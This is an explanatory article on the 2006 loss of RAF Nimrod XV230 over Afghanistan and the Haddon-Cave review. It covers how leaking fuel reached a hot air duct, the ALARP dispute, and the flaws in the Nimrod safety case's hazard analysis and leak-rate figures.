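# The Nimrod XV230 safety case and the Haddon-Cave review

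## Safety cases, the crash and the inquiry

Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over southern Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and crashed near Kandahar. All 14 people aboard died, the heaviest loss of British service personnel in a single incident in theatre since the Falklands War of 1982. Fuel had escaped inside the airframe and ignited against a pipe that carried hot air from the engines; enemy action played no part. In the years before the crash, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors had written a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting, and writing one should reveal dangers like this. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the loss and reported in October 2009. In *Haddon Cave Report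 Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of his executive summary, he concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. The Military Aviation Authority now uses the Nimrod in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* as its example of how a safety case can fail.

### The last flight

The Nimrod was derived from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, on 2 October 1969, and was almost 37 years old by September 2006. Its parent unit was 120 Squadron at RAF Kinloss in Scotland, but it was flying over Afghanistan from Muscat-Seeb airport in Oman, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident British Aerospace Nimrod MR.2 XV230, Saturday 2 September 2006*. Twelve crew and two passengers were aboard. The crew had reached the base on 21 August and had since flown three sorties with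 no significant faults in the aircraft.

The RAF's Board of Inquiry reconstructed the flight, much of it to the second. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230*, which summarises the Board's work, gives the times in Greenwich Mean Time, four and a half hours behind local time. XV230 took off at 09:13. At about 11:00 it met an RAF TriStar tanker and took on 22,000 lb of fuel, roughly ten tonnes, in about ten minutes. At 11:11:33, about 90 seconds after refuelling ended, warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in the elevator bay came on almost together. (*Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the consultancy Aerossurance, puts the warnings eleven minutes after refuelling, which fits the official times only if counted from the start of refuelling.) Smoke entered the cabin, and within a minute the aircraft lost pressure because the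 fire had burned through the pressure hull. Within two minutes the camera operator reported flames behind the starboard engines.

The crew began their emergency drills at once. At 11:14:10 they transmitted a MAYDAY and turned for Kandahar airfield. At 11:16:54 the pilot of an RAF Harrier saw the Nimrod in what looked like a controlled descent, with flames coming from the root of the starboard wing and from the rear fuselage. Forty-five seconds later, just over six minutes after the first warning, he reported that it had exploded.

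Nothing the crew did could have changed the outcome. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the offshore oil industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) explained that the fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach in flight and that had no automatic fire suppression. The crew also could not tell at first how serious the fire was because the aircraft had too little fire-reporting equipment, as FlightGlobal noted in its coverage of the Board's findings.

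### The Board of Inquiry

The Board consisted of a Wing Commander and two Squadron Leaders from the Nimrod headquarters at Kinloss, and it had almost no wreckage to examine. A search and rescue team reached the site at 12:07 and found no survivors. Canadian soldiers secured the ground at 12:57, and a 22-man RAF Regiment patrol joined them at 14:30. The site was hard to defend because it lay in a hollow with houses on the higher ground around it, so the troops gave priority to the bodies, personal effects and classified equipment. The next morning the Canadians left to support units fighting the Taliban, several hundred local people began to enter the site, and at 09:10 the RAF withdrew its patrol by air. Most of the wreckage disappeared soon afterwards. The Board's members never visited the site and worked from photographs, witness interviews, the accident data recorder and a badly damaged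 section of the mission tape.

The Board spent seven months working out a probable cause from this evidence and made 33 recommendations. It did not claim certainty, and the MOD's press notice, carried by WiredGov (2007), used the phrase "most likely scenario". Two outside bodies, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and the United States Air Force Safety Center, confirmed the main conclusions, and Haddon-Cave took them as a sound basis for his work. He later ranked the possible sources of the fuel differently, but had no doubt about what ignited it. The remaining uncertainty therefore does little to weaken the criticism of the safety case, since fuel from each plausible source would have reached the same hot pipe.

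### What a safety case is

Defence Standard 00-56, the MOD's standard for safety management, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular application in a particular environment.

Suppose the owner of an office building wants to show that its lift is safe. One claim is that the car will not fall if its cable breaks. The argument is that a brake under the car grips the guide rails and stops the car whenever it descends too fast. The evidence is the record of a test in which engineers released a fully loaded car and measured how far it slid. A sceptical reader can then check whether the evidence and argument support the claim. If the engineers tested an empty car, their record may be accurate but the claim is still unsupported. If a new tenant starts to move machinery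 heavier than the test load, the setting has changed and somebody has to make the argument again.

Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose doctoral work the Military Aviation Authority draws on heavily, observed that safety cases often present plenty of evidence but omit the argument, leaving the reader to guess how the evidence supports the claim. He held that an argument needs evidence to support it, and that no amount of evidence explains anything without an argument. He also thought that nobody can argue for safety without specifying the context of use.

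A safety case for an aircraft contains many claims. A top-level claim, for instance that the aircraft is safe to operate in its intended role, rests on supporting claims, each of which rests on evidence or on further claims. The evidence, such as test reports, design records and maintenance data, can be too much for one document, so engineers write a safety case report that summarises the argument and refers the reader to the rest. Kelly warned that the existence of such documents can be falsely reassuring. Haddon-Cave compared a safety case to a legal case, except that the law presumes a defendant innocent, whereas the people who present a safety case have to prove that the system is safe.

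Much of the work is finding hazards, conditions that could lead to an accident, and deciding what to do about them. The Military Aviation Authority reduces this to five questions: what the system is and how people will use it, what could go wrong, how bad it could be, what anyone has done or could do about it, and what happens if it still goes wrong. The engineers record the answers in a hazard log, which has an entry for every hazard. For the lift, one entry would be a cable break with passengers aboard. It would list the possible causes, the brake as mitigation, a risk grade, and a status that stays open until someone finishes the analysis.

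Sentencing a hazard means settling that grade. An engineer judges how severe the accident would be and how likely it is, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. A cable break would kill people, but with a properly tested brake a fatal fall might be so improbable that the owner can accept the remaining risk. If the brake is untested, the hazard deserves a much worse grade. A grade is therefore only as reliable as the facts behind it, and a reader of the log can't tell from a confident grade alone whether those facts exist.

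British practice adds a further test, ALARP, which stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit. To use invented figures, suppose that the lift's remaining risk represents £10,000 of expected harm, and that a second brake would remove nearly all of it. The owner must fit the brake if it costs £3,000, and probably even if it costs £12,000, because that is not grossly more than the benefit. The owner could decline to rebuild the shaft for £2 million to gain the same £10,000. ALARP is separate from the question of whether a risk is tolerable, because a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be too high to accept. MOD policy now requires risks to be both ALARP and tolerable.

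At the XV230 inquest in May 2008, Andrew Walker, the assistant deputy coroner for Oxfordshire, urged the Ministry of Defence (MOD) to ground the Nimrod fleet until its risks were "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and spoke of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave wrote in his report that the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP and that the remark was unjustified. He attributed the failings to structure, culture and procedure, not to indifference at the MOD.

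### Where the requirement came from

For most of the twentieth century, British law on workplace safety gave each industry its own detailed rules, which officials usually wrote after an accident and which lagged behind the technology. Nuclear power was an early exception, because the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 set up a licensing regime that required operators to produce safety cases. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which followed a review by a committee under Lord Robens, set goals instead and left those who created a risk to work out how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries widely adopted them to show compliance.

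The decisive event was the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, by an explosion and fires that killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. RAF Nimrods circled overhead that night to help co-ordinate the rescue. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and as a result the UK authorities committed to new regulations requiring operators to prepare safety cases (Barrell, 1992). The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. Cullen saw a safety case as "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities" and as part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator, so submitting a report once was not enough. Haddon-Cave has acknowledged a huge debt to Cullen's thinking, and much of his later criticism of the Nimrod work amounts to measuring it against that definition.

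In September 2002, new regulations made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft and other military equipment. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue that their own part is safe, which works because airliners fly in stable and well-understood conditions. Military aircraft take on new roles in hostile places, so the Military Aviation Authority argues that they need one case covering machine, people and environment.

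The rule came very late in the Nimrod's life. One of the chief benefits of a safety case is that engineers can remove hazards from a design before the aircraft is built, but the Nimrod's design dated from the 1960s, with major additions in about 1979 and 1989, and the fleet had been flying for three decades. A safety case could still provide a fresh and systematic look at everything added to the airframe over those years, and Haddon-Cave regarded it as the best opportunity anyone had to catch the flaws.

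### Customer, author and adviser

Work on the Nimrod Safety Case ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost about £400,000, according to Aerossurance. The customer was the Nimrod Integrated Project Team (IPT), led by Group Captain George Baber. It was the MOD team responsible for supporting the aircraft in service and for its safety case. Such teams were then new. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* of his report, Haddon-Cave traced them to a study of defence procurement that the consultants McKinsey delivered in February 1998 and that the government built into its Strategic Defence Review the same year.

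BAE Systems prepared the first two phases of the safety case. Its predecessor Hawker Siddeley had built the Nimrod, and another predecessor, British Aerospace, had later modified it. The IPT carried out the third phase itself and decided how to treat the risks that were still outstanding. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had once been part of the MOD's research agency, acted as independent adviser.

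This arrangement was supposed to provide two checks on the work. The IPT would act as an intelligent customer, a buyer who knows enough to question what a contractor delivers, and QinetiQ would provide an outside view. Haddon-Cave found that both checks had failed, as had the work itself, which he called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The arrangement also fit poorly with Cullen's idea of an operator demonstrating safety to itself, because a manufacturer did most of the demonstrating and the air and ground crews at Kinloss took no part.

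### The Nimrod Review

The Secretary of State for Defence, Des Browne, announced an independent review on 4 December 2007, when the Board of Inquiry's report came out. The terms of reference required Haddon-Cave to examine how the MOD had assured the airworthiness of the Nimrod MR2, XV230's version of the aircraft, since its introduction in 1979, including the hazard analysis, the safety case, maintenance and the response to earlier incidents. He was to say where responsibility lay. He was also to assess how organisations compile safety cases in general, taking account of the best civilian and military practice, and to make recommendations, in an interim report if necessary. He would have issued an interim report at once if he had found anything that threatened the fleet's immediate airworthiness, but he never felt the need.

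Haddon-Cave was a London barrister who specialised in aviation. He had worked on the defence side after the Manchester air disaster of 1985 and had represented survivors in the inquiry into the capsize of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. His Nimrod review took nearly two years. He had a small team of military and civilian staff, and help from NASA, the US military, the Civil Aviation Authority, British Airways and others.

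The review was not a statutory public inquiry, so Haddon-Cave could not compel anyone to give evidence. It sat in MOD premises, with some staff seconded from the ministry. These are fair grounds for suspicion, since the MOD was the inquiry's main subject. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought that the report removed this suspicion through its conclusions and by naming the people it blamed. It named ten people at the MOD, BAE Systems and QinetiQ, including two former Chiefs of Defence Logistics, who had run the MOD's support organisation. Before publication, Haddon-Cave wrote to those he expected to criticise, giving them a chance to respond. The MOD had already conceded the central point in March 2009, when it answered a legal claim by two of the bereaved families by accepting responsibility for the deaths and admitting that the aircraft had not been airworthy.

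The government laid *The Nimrod Review* (2009) before Parliament and published it on 28 October 2009, and it was out of print two days later. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* criticises Haddon-Cave for dating the decline of the MOD's airworthiness system to 1998 despite audits and senior witnesses that placed it earlier. If that is right, the account of why the MOD failed should start earlier and perhaps name other people. It would not change the account of what the IPT, BAE Systems and QinetiQ did with the safety case between 2001 and 2005.

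## How leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe

The fire on XV230 began in the starboard No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment where the right wing meets the fuselage. The wing's rear spar formed the front wall of the bay, the No. 7 fuel tank lay behind the bay, and a panel in the aircraft's skin formed the floor. Engineers call such a space "dry" because it should contain no loose fuel, but fuel pipes ran through this one, along with a duct carrying air at about 400 °C. The bay had no fire detector, so the crew's first warnings came from other compartments.

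No single designer put the fuel and the heat together. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three changes, made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

### Three changes in twenty years

Nimrod crews shut down engines on long patrols to save fuel, and needed compressed air to spin them up again. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the Cross-Feed duct, which carried hot compressed air from a running engine to a stopped one. Howard Duhon, an oil and gas engineer, wrote in the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *A "Normal" Accident* that the duct ran through the bottom of the dry bay, where any leaking fuel would pool. It also passed close to a tangle of fuel pipes with many couplings, the sealed joints between lengths of pipe. George Baber, the former leader of the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design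 flaw", Army Technology reported.

The flaw was less dangerous in 1969 because the duct was hot only while a crew was starting an engine, so a fire in the bay required a fuel leak at about the same time.

British Aerospace removed that protection in about 1979, when it turned the Nimrod into the MR2. The new version's additional electronics gave off more heat, so the company added a cooling unit in the tail, the Supplementary Conditioning Pack (SCP). The pack ran on hot air from the existing Cross-Feed duct, which therefore stayed hot for much of the flight. This brought no new fuel into the bay, but it increased the time during which a leak could meet hot metal. If engine starts had previously kept the duct hot for six minutes of an eight-hour sortie, and the SCP then ran for the whole sortie, a leak at a random moment would be 80 times as likely to do so.

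Engineers first fitted the Nimrod for air-to-air refuelling in a hurry in 1982, for the Falklands War, and British Aerospace installed a permanent version in about 1989. A tanker delivers fuel faster and at higher pressure than a pump on the ground, so it is more likely to overfill a tank. The No. 1 tank had a blow-off valve that let fuel out through the side of the aircraft when the pressure rose too high. On the ground this fuel fell on the tarmac, but in flight the airstream blew it back along the fuselage, and the dry bay was immediately behind the valve's outlet.

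In the mid-1980s, while testing the Nimrod AEW3, an airborne radar version that the government later cancelled, British Aerospace identified the risk that fuel from the No. 1 tank could reach a hot pipe. The RAF confirmed this to FlightGlobal after the Board of Inquiry reported, admitted that nobody had taken corrective action on the MR2, and called the omission "particularly disturbing". A contributor to *Haddon-Cave*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quoted a British Aerospace report in which the company's engineers worried that vented fuel might run down the skin into an air intake for the cooling pack in the tail. They suggested two inexpensive measures: switching the pack off before refuelling or altering the valve outlets.

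The hazard was unlikely to become apparent at the time, because a long-range aircraft patrolling the Atlantic seldom needs to refuel in flight. In-flight refuelling became more frequent when the RAF began to use the Nimrod heavily over Iraq and Afghanistan.

### The probable path of the fuel

The most likely account is that the No. 1 tank became too full near the end of XV230's last refuelling, and its valve opened. Fuel sprayed out and ran back along the outside of the fuselage. Some of it entered the dry bay through gaps around the panels and reached the duct.

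Insulation covered much of the duct but had gaps. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Board thought the fuel probably reached the metal at a gap between two types of insulation. A contributor to the PPRuNe discussion *Fuel Paths*, recalling the Board's press briefing, wrote that the Board had found this gap on most Nimrods and that the insulation would have held the fuel in place. Without this, fuel that splashes on a hot surface in moving air might blow away before it ignites. Haddon-Cave concluded that the most probable point of ignition was the SCP muff, an insulating cover on the part of the duct that fed the cooling pack.

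The duct was hot enough to ignite fuel vapour without a spark. According to a post in the PPRuNe discussion *Nimrod Information*, a QinetiQ scientist helped the Board rule out an electrical cause by showing that only high-energy sparks could ignite fuel at that altitude. The remaining possible ignition sources were the engines, which had their own fire extinguishers, and the hot air pipes.

The fire probably began to weaken the starboard wing, and after about five minutes the fuel in the tank at the base of the wing started to boil. The tank split, and the sudden drop in pressure made the fuel vaporise and explode, in what engineers call a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion. XV230 broke into four large pieces about 1,000 feet above the ground. The Board could not tell whether the explosion caused the break-up or the break-up caused the explosion.

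With the wreckage gone, this reconstruction depends on the recordings, the design and the experience of other flights, and that experience supports it. The Military Aviation Authority notes that crews and engineers already knew that fuel could come out of this valve during air-to-air refuelling, and that fuel running along the outside of the fuselage could get back in through joints and seals further aft. According to a summary of the Board's report quoted by EdSet100 (2008) in *Nimrod Information*, ground staff in the same theatre saw fuel dripping from the bomb bay after several sorties shortly before the crash, and found fuel in the valve's exit pipe. They generally thought the valve had opened during refuelling. The fuel in the No. 1 tank was then limited to 15,000 lb to deal with the overflow, but the hot duct stayed in use.

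### The rival sources

The Board considered an overflow and a leaking coupling equally likely. It thought it less likely that hot air escaping from the duct had damaged the fuel system's seals and caused a leak. Haddon-Cave, who had evidence that the Board had not seen, ranked the overflow first, a leaking coupling in the dry bay second, and damage from a failed duct a distant third. He still called the coupling "a realistic possibility", in a passage quoted by Aerossurance.

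There were good reasons to suspect a leaking coupling. The Nimrod's fuel system had more than 400 couplings, eight or nine of them in this bay, and leaks were common in service. Modelling after the accident suggested that refuelling could overload the couplings, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. The steady pressure was only 30 to 40 pounds per square inch (psi), but a valve that shuts quickly in a full pipe sends a shock back through the fuel, and these surges may have exceeded the 110 psi for which the couplings were designed. Nobody had analysed the surges before XV230 was lost. The rubber-like seals also lose their grip at between 70 and 80 °C, and those near the duct may have become that hot. From 2000 the RAF had also bought seals for one make of coupling, the Avimo, that swelled on contact with aircraft fuel. Engineers discovered the defect in 2005, but a year later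 the purchasing system still had the wrong specification.

Andrew Walker, the coroner, instead placed the source of the fuel further forward than the dry bay, in keeping with the Harrier pilot's first description of the fire. Haddon-Cave replied that this finding did not fit the realistic probabilities or the evidence Walker had heard. Some followers of the case still agree with Walker. They point to another Nimrod, XV235, whose crew saw fuel spraying from a coupling in the main refuelling line, well ahead of the dry bay.

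The XV235 incident shows that a coupling there could leak. The Harrier pilot's account is weaker support than it looks, because he saw the Nimrod more than five minutes after the first warning, when the fire had spread too far to show much about where it started.

The contributor who quoted the British Aerospace report proposed instead that overflowing fuel entered the intake of the cooling pack (SCP) and ignited there. He argued that the warning from the tail came first and the one from the bomb bay much later. The Ministry of Defence describes the two warnings as almost simultaneous, which removes the main support for his theory. Even in his theory, the fuel came from the blow-off valve and the SCP supplied the heat.

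### Whether to ground the fleet

In May 2008 the coroner, Andrew Walker, called for the Nimrods to be grounded, which started a separate dispute about what ALARP requires while repairs are unfinished. A contributor to another PPRuNe thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, took the inquest verdict to mean that the aircraft would not be airworthy until the MOD had carried out QinetiQ's recommendations, which it planned to do by the end of that year. Walker reasoned that if engineers have identified a worthwhile repair but not yet made it, the risk is higher than it need be, so the aircraft should stay on the ground.

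Haddon-Cave thought the misunderstanding was about time, because "reasonably practicable" includes a reasonable period in which to do the work. An operator who has identified a risk may keep operating while repairs proceed at a reasonable pace. Otherwise, a fleet would have to be grounded as soon as anyone identified an improvement.

His critics traced the phrase to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time and trouble. The critics took "time" to mean the loss of equipment while it was out of use, not extra time to deal with the risk. On that reading, the MOD had to compare the danger to the crews with the sacrifice of losing the Nimrod for some months, and could keep flying only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the danger.

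The two readings could give the same answer in 2008. Withdrawing reconnaissance aircraft from a war has serious consequences, and the danger of flying them had fallen. Immediately after the crash, the RAF had stopped using the SCP and its supply pipe in flight, which kept the duct cold and removed the most likely source of ignition for leaking fuel. This is a better argument against grounding the aircraft than any definition of ALARP, but it could not have justified flying with the duct hot before September 2006.

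### The burst duct in XV227

The fleet had a serious warning in November 2004, 22 months before the crash, when the SCP duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227, and hot air escaped into the surrounding structure. A post in *Nimrod Information* reproduces what appears to be part of the incident report. The damage extended to the underside of the starboard wing, the front face of the No. 7 tank, control cables and wiring. Heat had also ruined the seals of some fuel couplings, which were leaking.

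Corrosion inside the duct had caused the failure. Nobody had found it because the RAF had no maintenance policy for the duct, which the investigators counted as a contributory factor. Sensors elsewhere in the hot air system could warn a crew of a leak, but there were none on this duct or on the part of the Cross-Feed duct that passed through the bomb bay.

XV227 had come close to a fire in which escaping hot air breaks the seals and fuel leaks out beside the duct. The Board and Haddon-Cave both later ranked this mechanism third for XV230. Haddon-Cave called the XV227 incident a "wake up call", but after it the Nimrod IPT let crews keep using the SCP, and nobody reopened the safety case.

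Even an intact duct was hot enough to ignite fuel. Looking for corrosion and replacing worn ducts, the obvious lesson from the rupture on XV227, would have reduced the chance of another rupture but would not have removed this ignition source.

### Whether anything failed

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told a nuclear industry conference that the loss was a "pure technical failure". However, the Military Aviation Authority, in its current manual, considers it "at least as likely as not" that no part failed. The duct was hot and the blow-off valve opened, as their designers intended.

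The authority's odds follow from the ranking of the fuel sources. The Board judged an overflow, in which nothing breaks, as likely as a leak from a failed coupling. Haddon-Cave's later evidence made the overflow seem more likely. His findings therefore support the manual better than they support his phrase. The disagreement is partly about wording, since he was contrasting a technical cause with enemy or friendly fire, and he had always blamed flaws in the design.

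The manual overstates its point when it describes XV230 as correctly maintained and in its designed condition, because it also records that the insulation on the Nimrod's hot air ducts had gaps and was in poor condition in places. If worn insulation let the fuel touch the metal on XV230, age and upkeep also contributed, even if the valve and the duct worked perfectly.

When an accident starts with a broken part, engineers can make the part stronger, inspect it more often or replace it sooner, and they can estimate the risk from how often such parts break. None of that helps with an overflow, which would have been just as dangerous if the valve had always opened when it should. The risk depended on how often the valve opened in flight, and engineers could discover the danger only by considering the valve, the airflow, the gaps in the panels and the duct together.

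The overflow that probably destroyed XV230 involved a valve and a duct that both worked, so mechanics at Kinloss had no fault to find, such as a worn seal. Preventing the fire fell to the engineers who approved each modification and, after 2001, to those who wrote the safety case. An engineer who went through the aircraft part by part, asking how each could break, would have listed a ruptured duct like XV227's but could still have missed the overflow.

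## How the safety case found and graded hazards

Engineers use zonal hazard analysis to find dangers like the one in the dry bay. They divide an aircraft into compartments, inspect each one, and consider how its contents could affect one another because of where they are. BAE Systems did this analysis in the first two phases of the Nimrod Safety Case. Its engineers then had to grade the hazards they had listed and gather evidence that each was under control.

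The safety case listed the risk of fire from the Cross-Feed/SCP duct as Hazard H73. But when BAE Systems finished its two phases of the work, H73 had no risk grade and its analysis was incomplete. Several of the facts recorded about the compartment containing the duct were also wrong.

### Why engineers analyse an aircraft by place

Most safety analysis is organised by function. An engineer takes the fuel system, works out how each part could fail, estimates how often, and combines the estimates, usually assuming that failures in different systems are independent. If a fuel coupling leaks once in 10,000 flying hours, a hot air duct bursts equally often, and the failures are independent, both will happen in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if the duct runs beside the coupling and the escaping air ruins the seal, as happened on XV227, one burst causes both failures, and they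 occur together about once in 10,000 hours. Assuming independence then underestimates the risk by a factor of 10,000, even though both failure rates are correct.

Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, define a zonal hazard as an "unsafe interaction between one system and another" that arises from their positions. The cause may be a fault, such as a leaking joint, or a normal property, such as the temperature of a pipe in use, so the method can identify hazards even where nothing is broken. Routine maintenance inspections of the same compartments are meant to find and fix faults, so a mechanic who tightens a dripping joint has no reason to record that a hot pipe runs underneath.

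Jones and Wilson wrote their guide at QinetiQ, for the MOD's research laboratory. QinetiQ had carried out zonal analyses on about a dozen types of military aircraft, but it had also been the independent adviser on the Nimrod Safety Case, and Haddon-Cave had criticised it. The guide's assurance that anyone who follows it will have dealt with his main criticisms therefore deserves some caution. The guide is still useful for judging the Nimrod work because it ties specific advice to numbered paragraphs of the review.

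The main civil guidance on zonal analysis dates from 1996, so engineers working in 2001 can fairly be judged against it, though not against every detail of a guide from 2016. The worst errors in the Nimrod work were mistakes of fact that needed no special method to avoid.

### Zones and inspections

Jones and Wilson advise a team to use the aircraft's existing maintenance zones, since the people who work on it know them, and to merge neighbouring zones that have no physical barrier between them. The team then chooses aircraft to inspect, which must cover all the fleet's modifications and include at least one of every version in service. A stripped airframe from a training school helps an engineer see the layout but is no substitute for an aircraft that flies. On an old fleet, the choice of aircraft can affect the findings, because insulation may be intact on one Nimrod and torn on another.

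The guide allows half an hour to inspect a compartment that holds only structure, and four to eight hours for one crowded with equipment. Inspecting 100 zones at eight hours each would take 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks for a single team. The Nimrod Safety Case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, according to the review as quoted by Pennington. Even excluding the time spent on the third phase, that was long enough for careful inspections. But Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had planned Phases 1 and 2 poorly, rushed the work and cut corners.

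An engineer inspecting the dry bay in a hangar, with the engines off and the ducts cold, could see where the Cross-Feed duct ran but not how hot it became or how long it stayed hot on a patrol. Somebody had to ask a flight engineer for that information. Jones and Wilson therefore want mechanics and aircrew to join the safety engineers, and the company responsible for the design to supply operating temperatures and pressures. BAE Systems could supply those figures itself, but Haddon-Cave blamed the Nimrod IPT for failing to involve the air and ground crews.

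Jones and Wilson also used the review's criticisms to draw lessons about inspectors. The team should train on the worksheets and visit the zones before starting. Inspectors should record the actual condition of a compartment, such as torn insulation, with a photograph where possible. The people who inspect a compartment should also grade its hazards, because otherwise the graders have to work from the inspectors' notes. The Nimrod team presumably fell short on each point, since the lessons come from paragraphs about its work.

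### From inspection to a list of hazards

An inspector's notes must still be turned into entries in a hazard log. Jones and Wilson illustrate this step with a case from another aircraft, in which a joint in a fuel pipe was close to a valve that carried hot air. Their engineer records two causes, a possible leak and a surface hot enough to ignite fuel, and links them to an accident, a fire and explosion. The remedy is a shield between the joint and the valve.

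An engineer who treated H73 the same way would have listed two causes, the fuel couplings in the bay and the bare patches on a duct at about 400 °C. The engineer would also have recorded that the duct was hot whenever the cooling pack was running, and that the crew could not reach or put out a fire there. The remedy could have been simply to switch off the cooling pack in flight, as the RAF did immediately after the crash.

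The overflow from the No. 1 tank was harder to find because it began outside the compartment. Jones and Wilson call this a cross-zonal hazard, meaning that the cause is in one zone and the damage in another. An inspector in the dry bay could not see the blow-off valve, which was further forward on the aircraft. To find the hazard, the team had to end its work on each zone by asking what could enter from neighbouring zones, including along the outer skin. According to Jones and Wilson, the review expected a comprehensive search for interactions with adjacent zones as well as a physical survey.

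Earlier flights had already revealed the path of the fuel, so the team did not need to work it out from first principles. The Military Aviation Authority therefore treats the omission as a failure both to review in-service reports and to search rigorously.

The normal operation of the Nimrod's valve was enough to raise the question of where the fuel went, which weakens the defence that no search can find everything. Jones and Wilson accept that no search can, since nobody knows every way a component can misbehave, and tracing every wire in a single bundle on an old aircraft could take many working hours. They advise engineers to set a sensible limit and write it down.

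Proper analysis of H73 could have prevented the accident even if nobody had found the overflow. If BAE Systems or the IPT had dealt with the heat to guard against leaking couplings, they would also have protected the aircraft against fuel from the valve.

### Grading the fire

A fire beside a fuel tank could destroy the aircraft, so the severity of H73 was easy to judge and its grade depended on likelihood. A fatal fire required fuel in the bay, a hot duct, exposed metal, and no means of putting the fire out, all at the same time. The Military Aviation Authority compared the safety case with the aircraft on each of these points.

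| Condition for a fatal fire | In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel from a coupling | Leakage "improbable", with a coupling leak once in a million flying hours | About 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |
| Fuel from outside the bay | No hazard from the blow-off valve's position | Valve immediately forward of the bay, and fuel known to come out of it during refuelling |
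| A hot duct | Cross-Feed duct in use only during engine start | Duct in routine use throughout flight, to supply the cooling pack |
| Exposed metal | Insulation keeps the surface cooler than the air inside | Gaps in the insulation, some ducting with none, and some insulation in poor condition |
| No means of stopping the fire | Fire detection and suppression in the zone | Neither |

Each of these errors made a fire appear less likely or less dangerous than it was. The authority quotes the safety case without separating BAE Systems' work from the IPT's third phase, so some of the wording may not be the company's.

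### The leak rate

According to the safety case, its leak figure was based on "in-service data". That claim can be roughly checked against the counts the authority takes from the Nimrod Review: 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and "a leak per fortnight", or about 26 a year, among operational aircraft by 2006.

At one leak per million flying hours, a fleet would need 26 million flying hours to have 26 leaks. That is nearly 3,000 aircraft flying nonstop for a year. The RAF had 18 Nimrods in 2008, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod fuel leaks exceed 300 mark*.

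The exact gap depends on how many hours the fleet flew in a year, which is limited by the number of aircraft. This estimate assumes 20 aircraft in 2006, since the fleet had lost at least XV230 by 2008. If all 20 had flown without a break, they would have logged 175,200 hours, and 26 leaks would mean one every 6,700 hours. That is about 150 times the rate in the safety case, and it is the smallest possible gap if the safety case's figure referred to a whole aircraft. If each aircraft instead flew 500 hours a year, a figure assumed only for illustration, the fleet flew 10,000 hours and a coupling leaked about every 385 hours, or 2,600 times the safety case rate.

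Much of that gap could come from comparing different units. The authority's phrase, "a leak from a fuel coupling", could also describe the rate for each coupling. The Nimrod had more than 400 couplings, so one leak per million hours for each would mean one leak per aircraft every 2,500 hours. Over the assumed 10,000 hours a year, the fleet would then have four leaks against the 26 counted, which reduces the gap from a factor of 2,600 to six or seven. For that rate to account for all 26 leaks, each of the 20 aircraft would have had to fly 3,250 hours a year, or nearly nine hours every day.

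The comparison also depends on what counts as a leak. An analyst might count only leaks large enough to feed a fire, whereas maintenance records include drips. If the rate was per coupling and only about one recorded leak in seven was serious, the figure of one in a million would be about right. Official counts varied with what they included. A ministerial answer to Parliament in May 2007, reproduced in *Nimrod Information*, gave 25 leaks in the six months after September 2006, about one a week, but included tanks and pipes as well as couplings. Irwin Mitchell later reported that a published total of 111 leaks since the crash covered only the tanks inside the fuselage, and that the full number was over 300.

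Other considerations widen the gap. Jones and Wilson warn that engineers do not record every leak, and that joints seldom perform as well in service as their manufacturers claim. They recommend orders requiring crews to report faults in components whose leaks could start a fire. The Nimrod fleet had no such source of data, and Haddon-Cave criticised the failure to monitor leak trends between 1998 and 2006. The company's analysts therefore had no leak rate to look up, and part of the blame for the figure belongs to the MOD.

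The authority's verdict that the figure was far too optimistic is sound if the figure applied to the whole aircraft, but less certain if it applied to each coupling. However, the safety case used the figure to support a statement that leakage from fuel pipes was improbable, and a per-coupling figure cannot support that. An aircraft with 400 couplings has 400 places where a leak could occur, so an analyst who meant the figure per coupling had to multiply it by the number of couplings in the aircraft or the bay before drawing any conclusion about either.

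Jones and Wilson give the MOD's present target as a total risk of losing an aircraft or its people in the order of one in a million per flying hour. If couplings anywhere on a Nimrod leaked only once in a million hours, fires from those leaks would meet the target even if every leak destroyed the aircraft, so the engineer could grade H73 without knowing anything about the duct.

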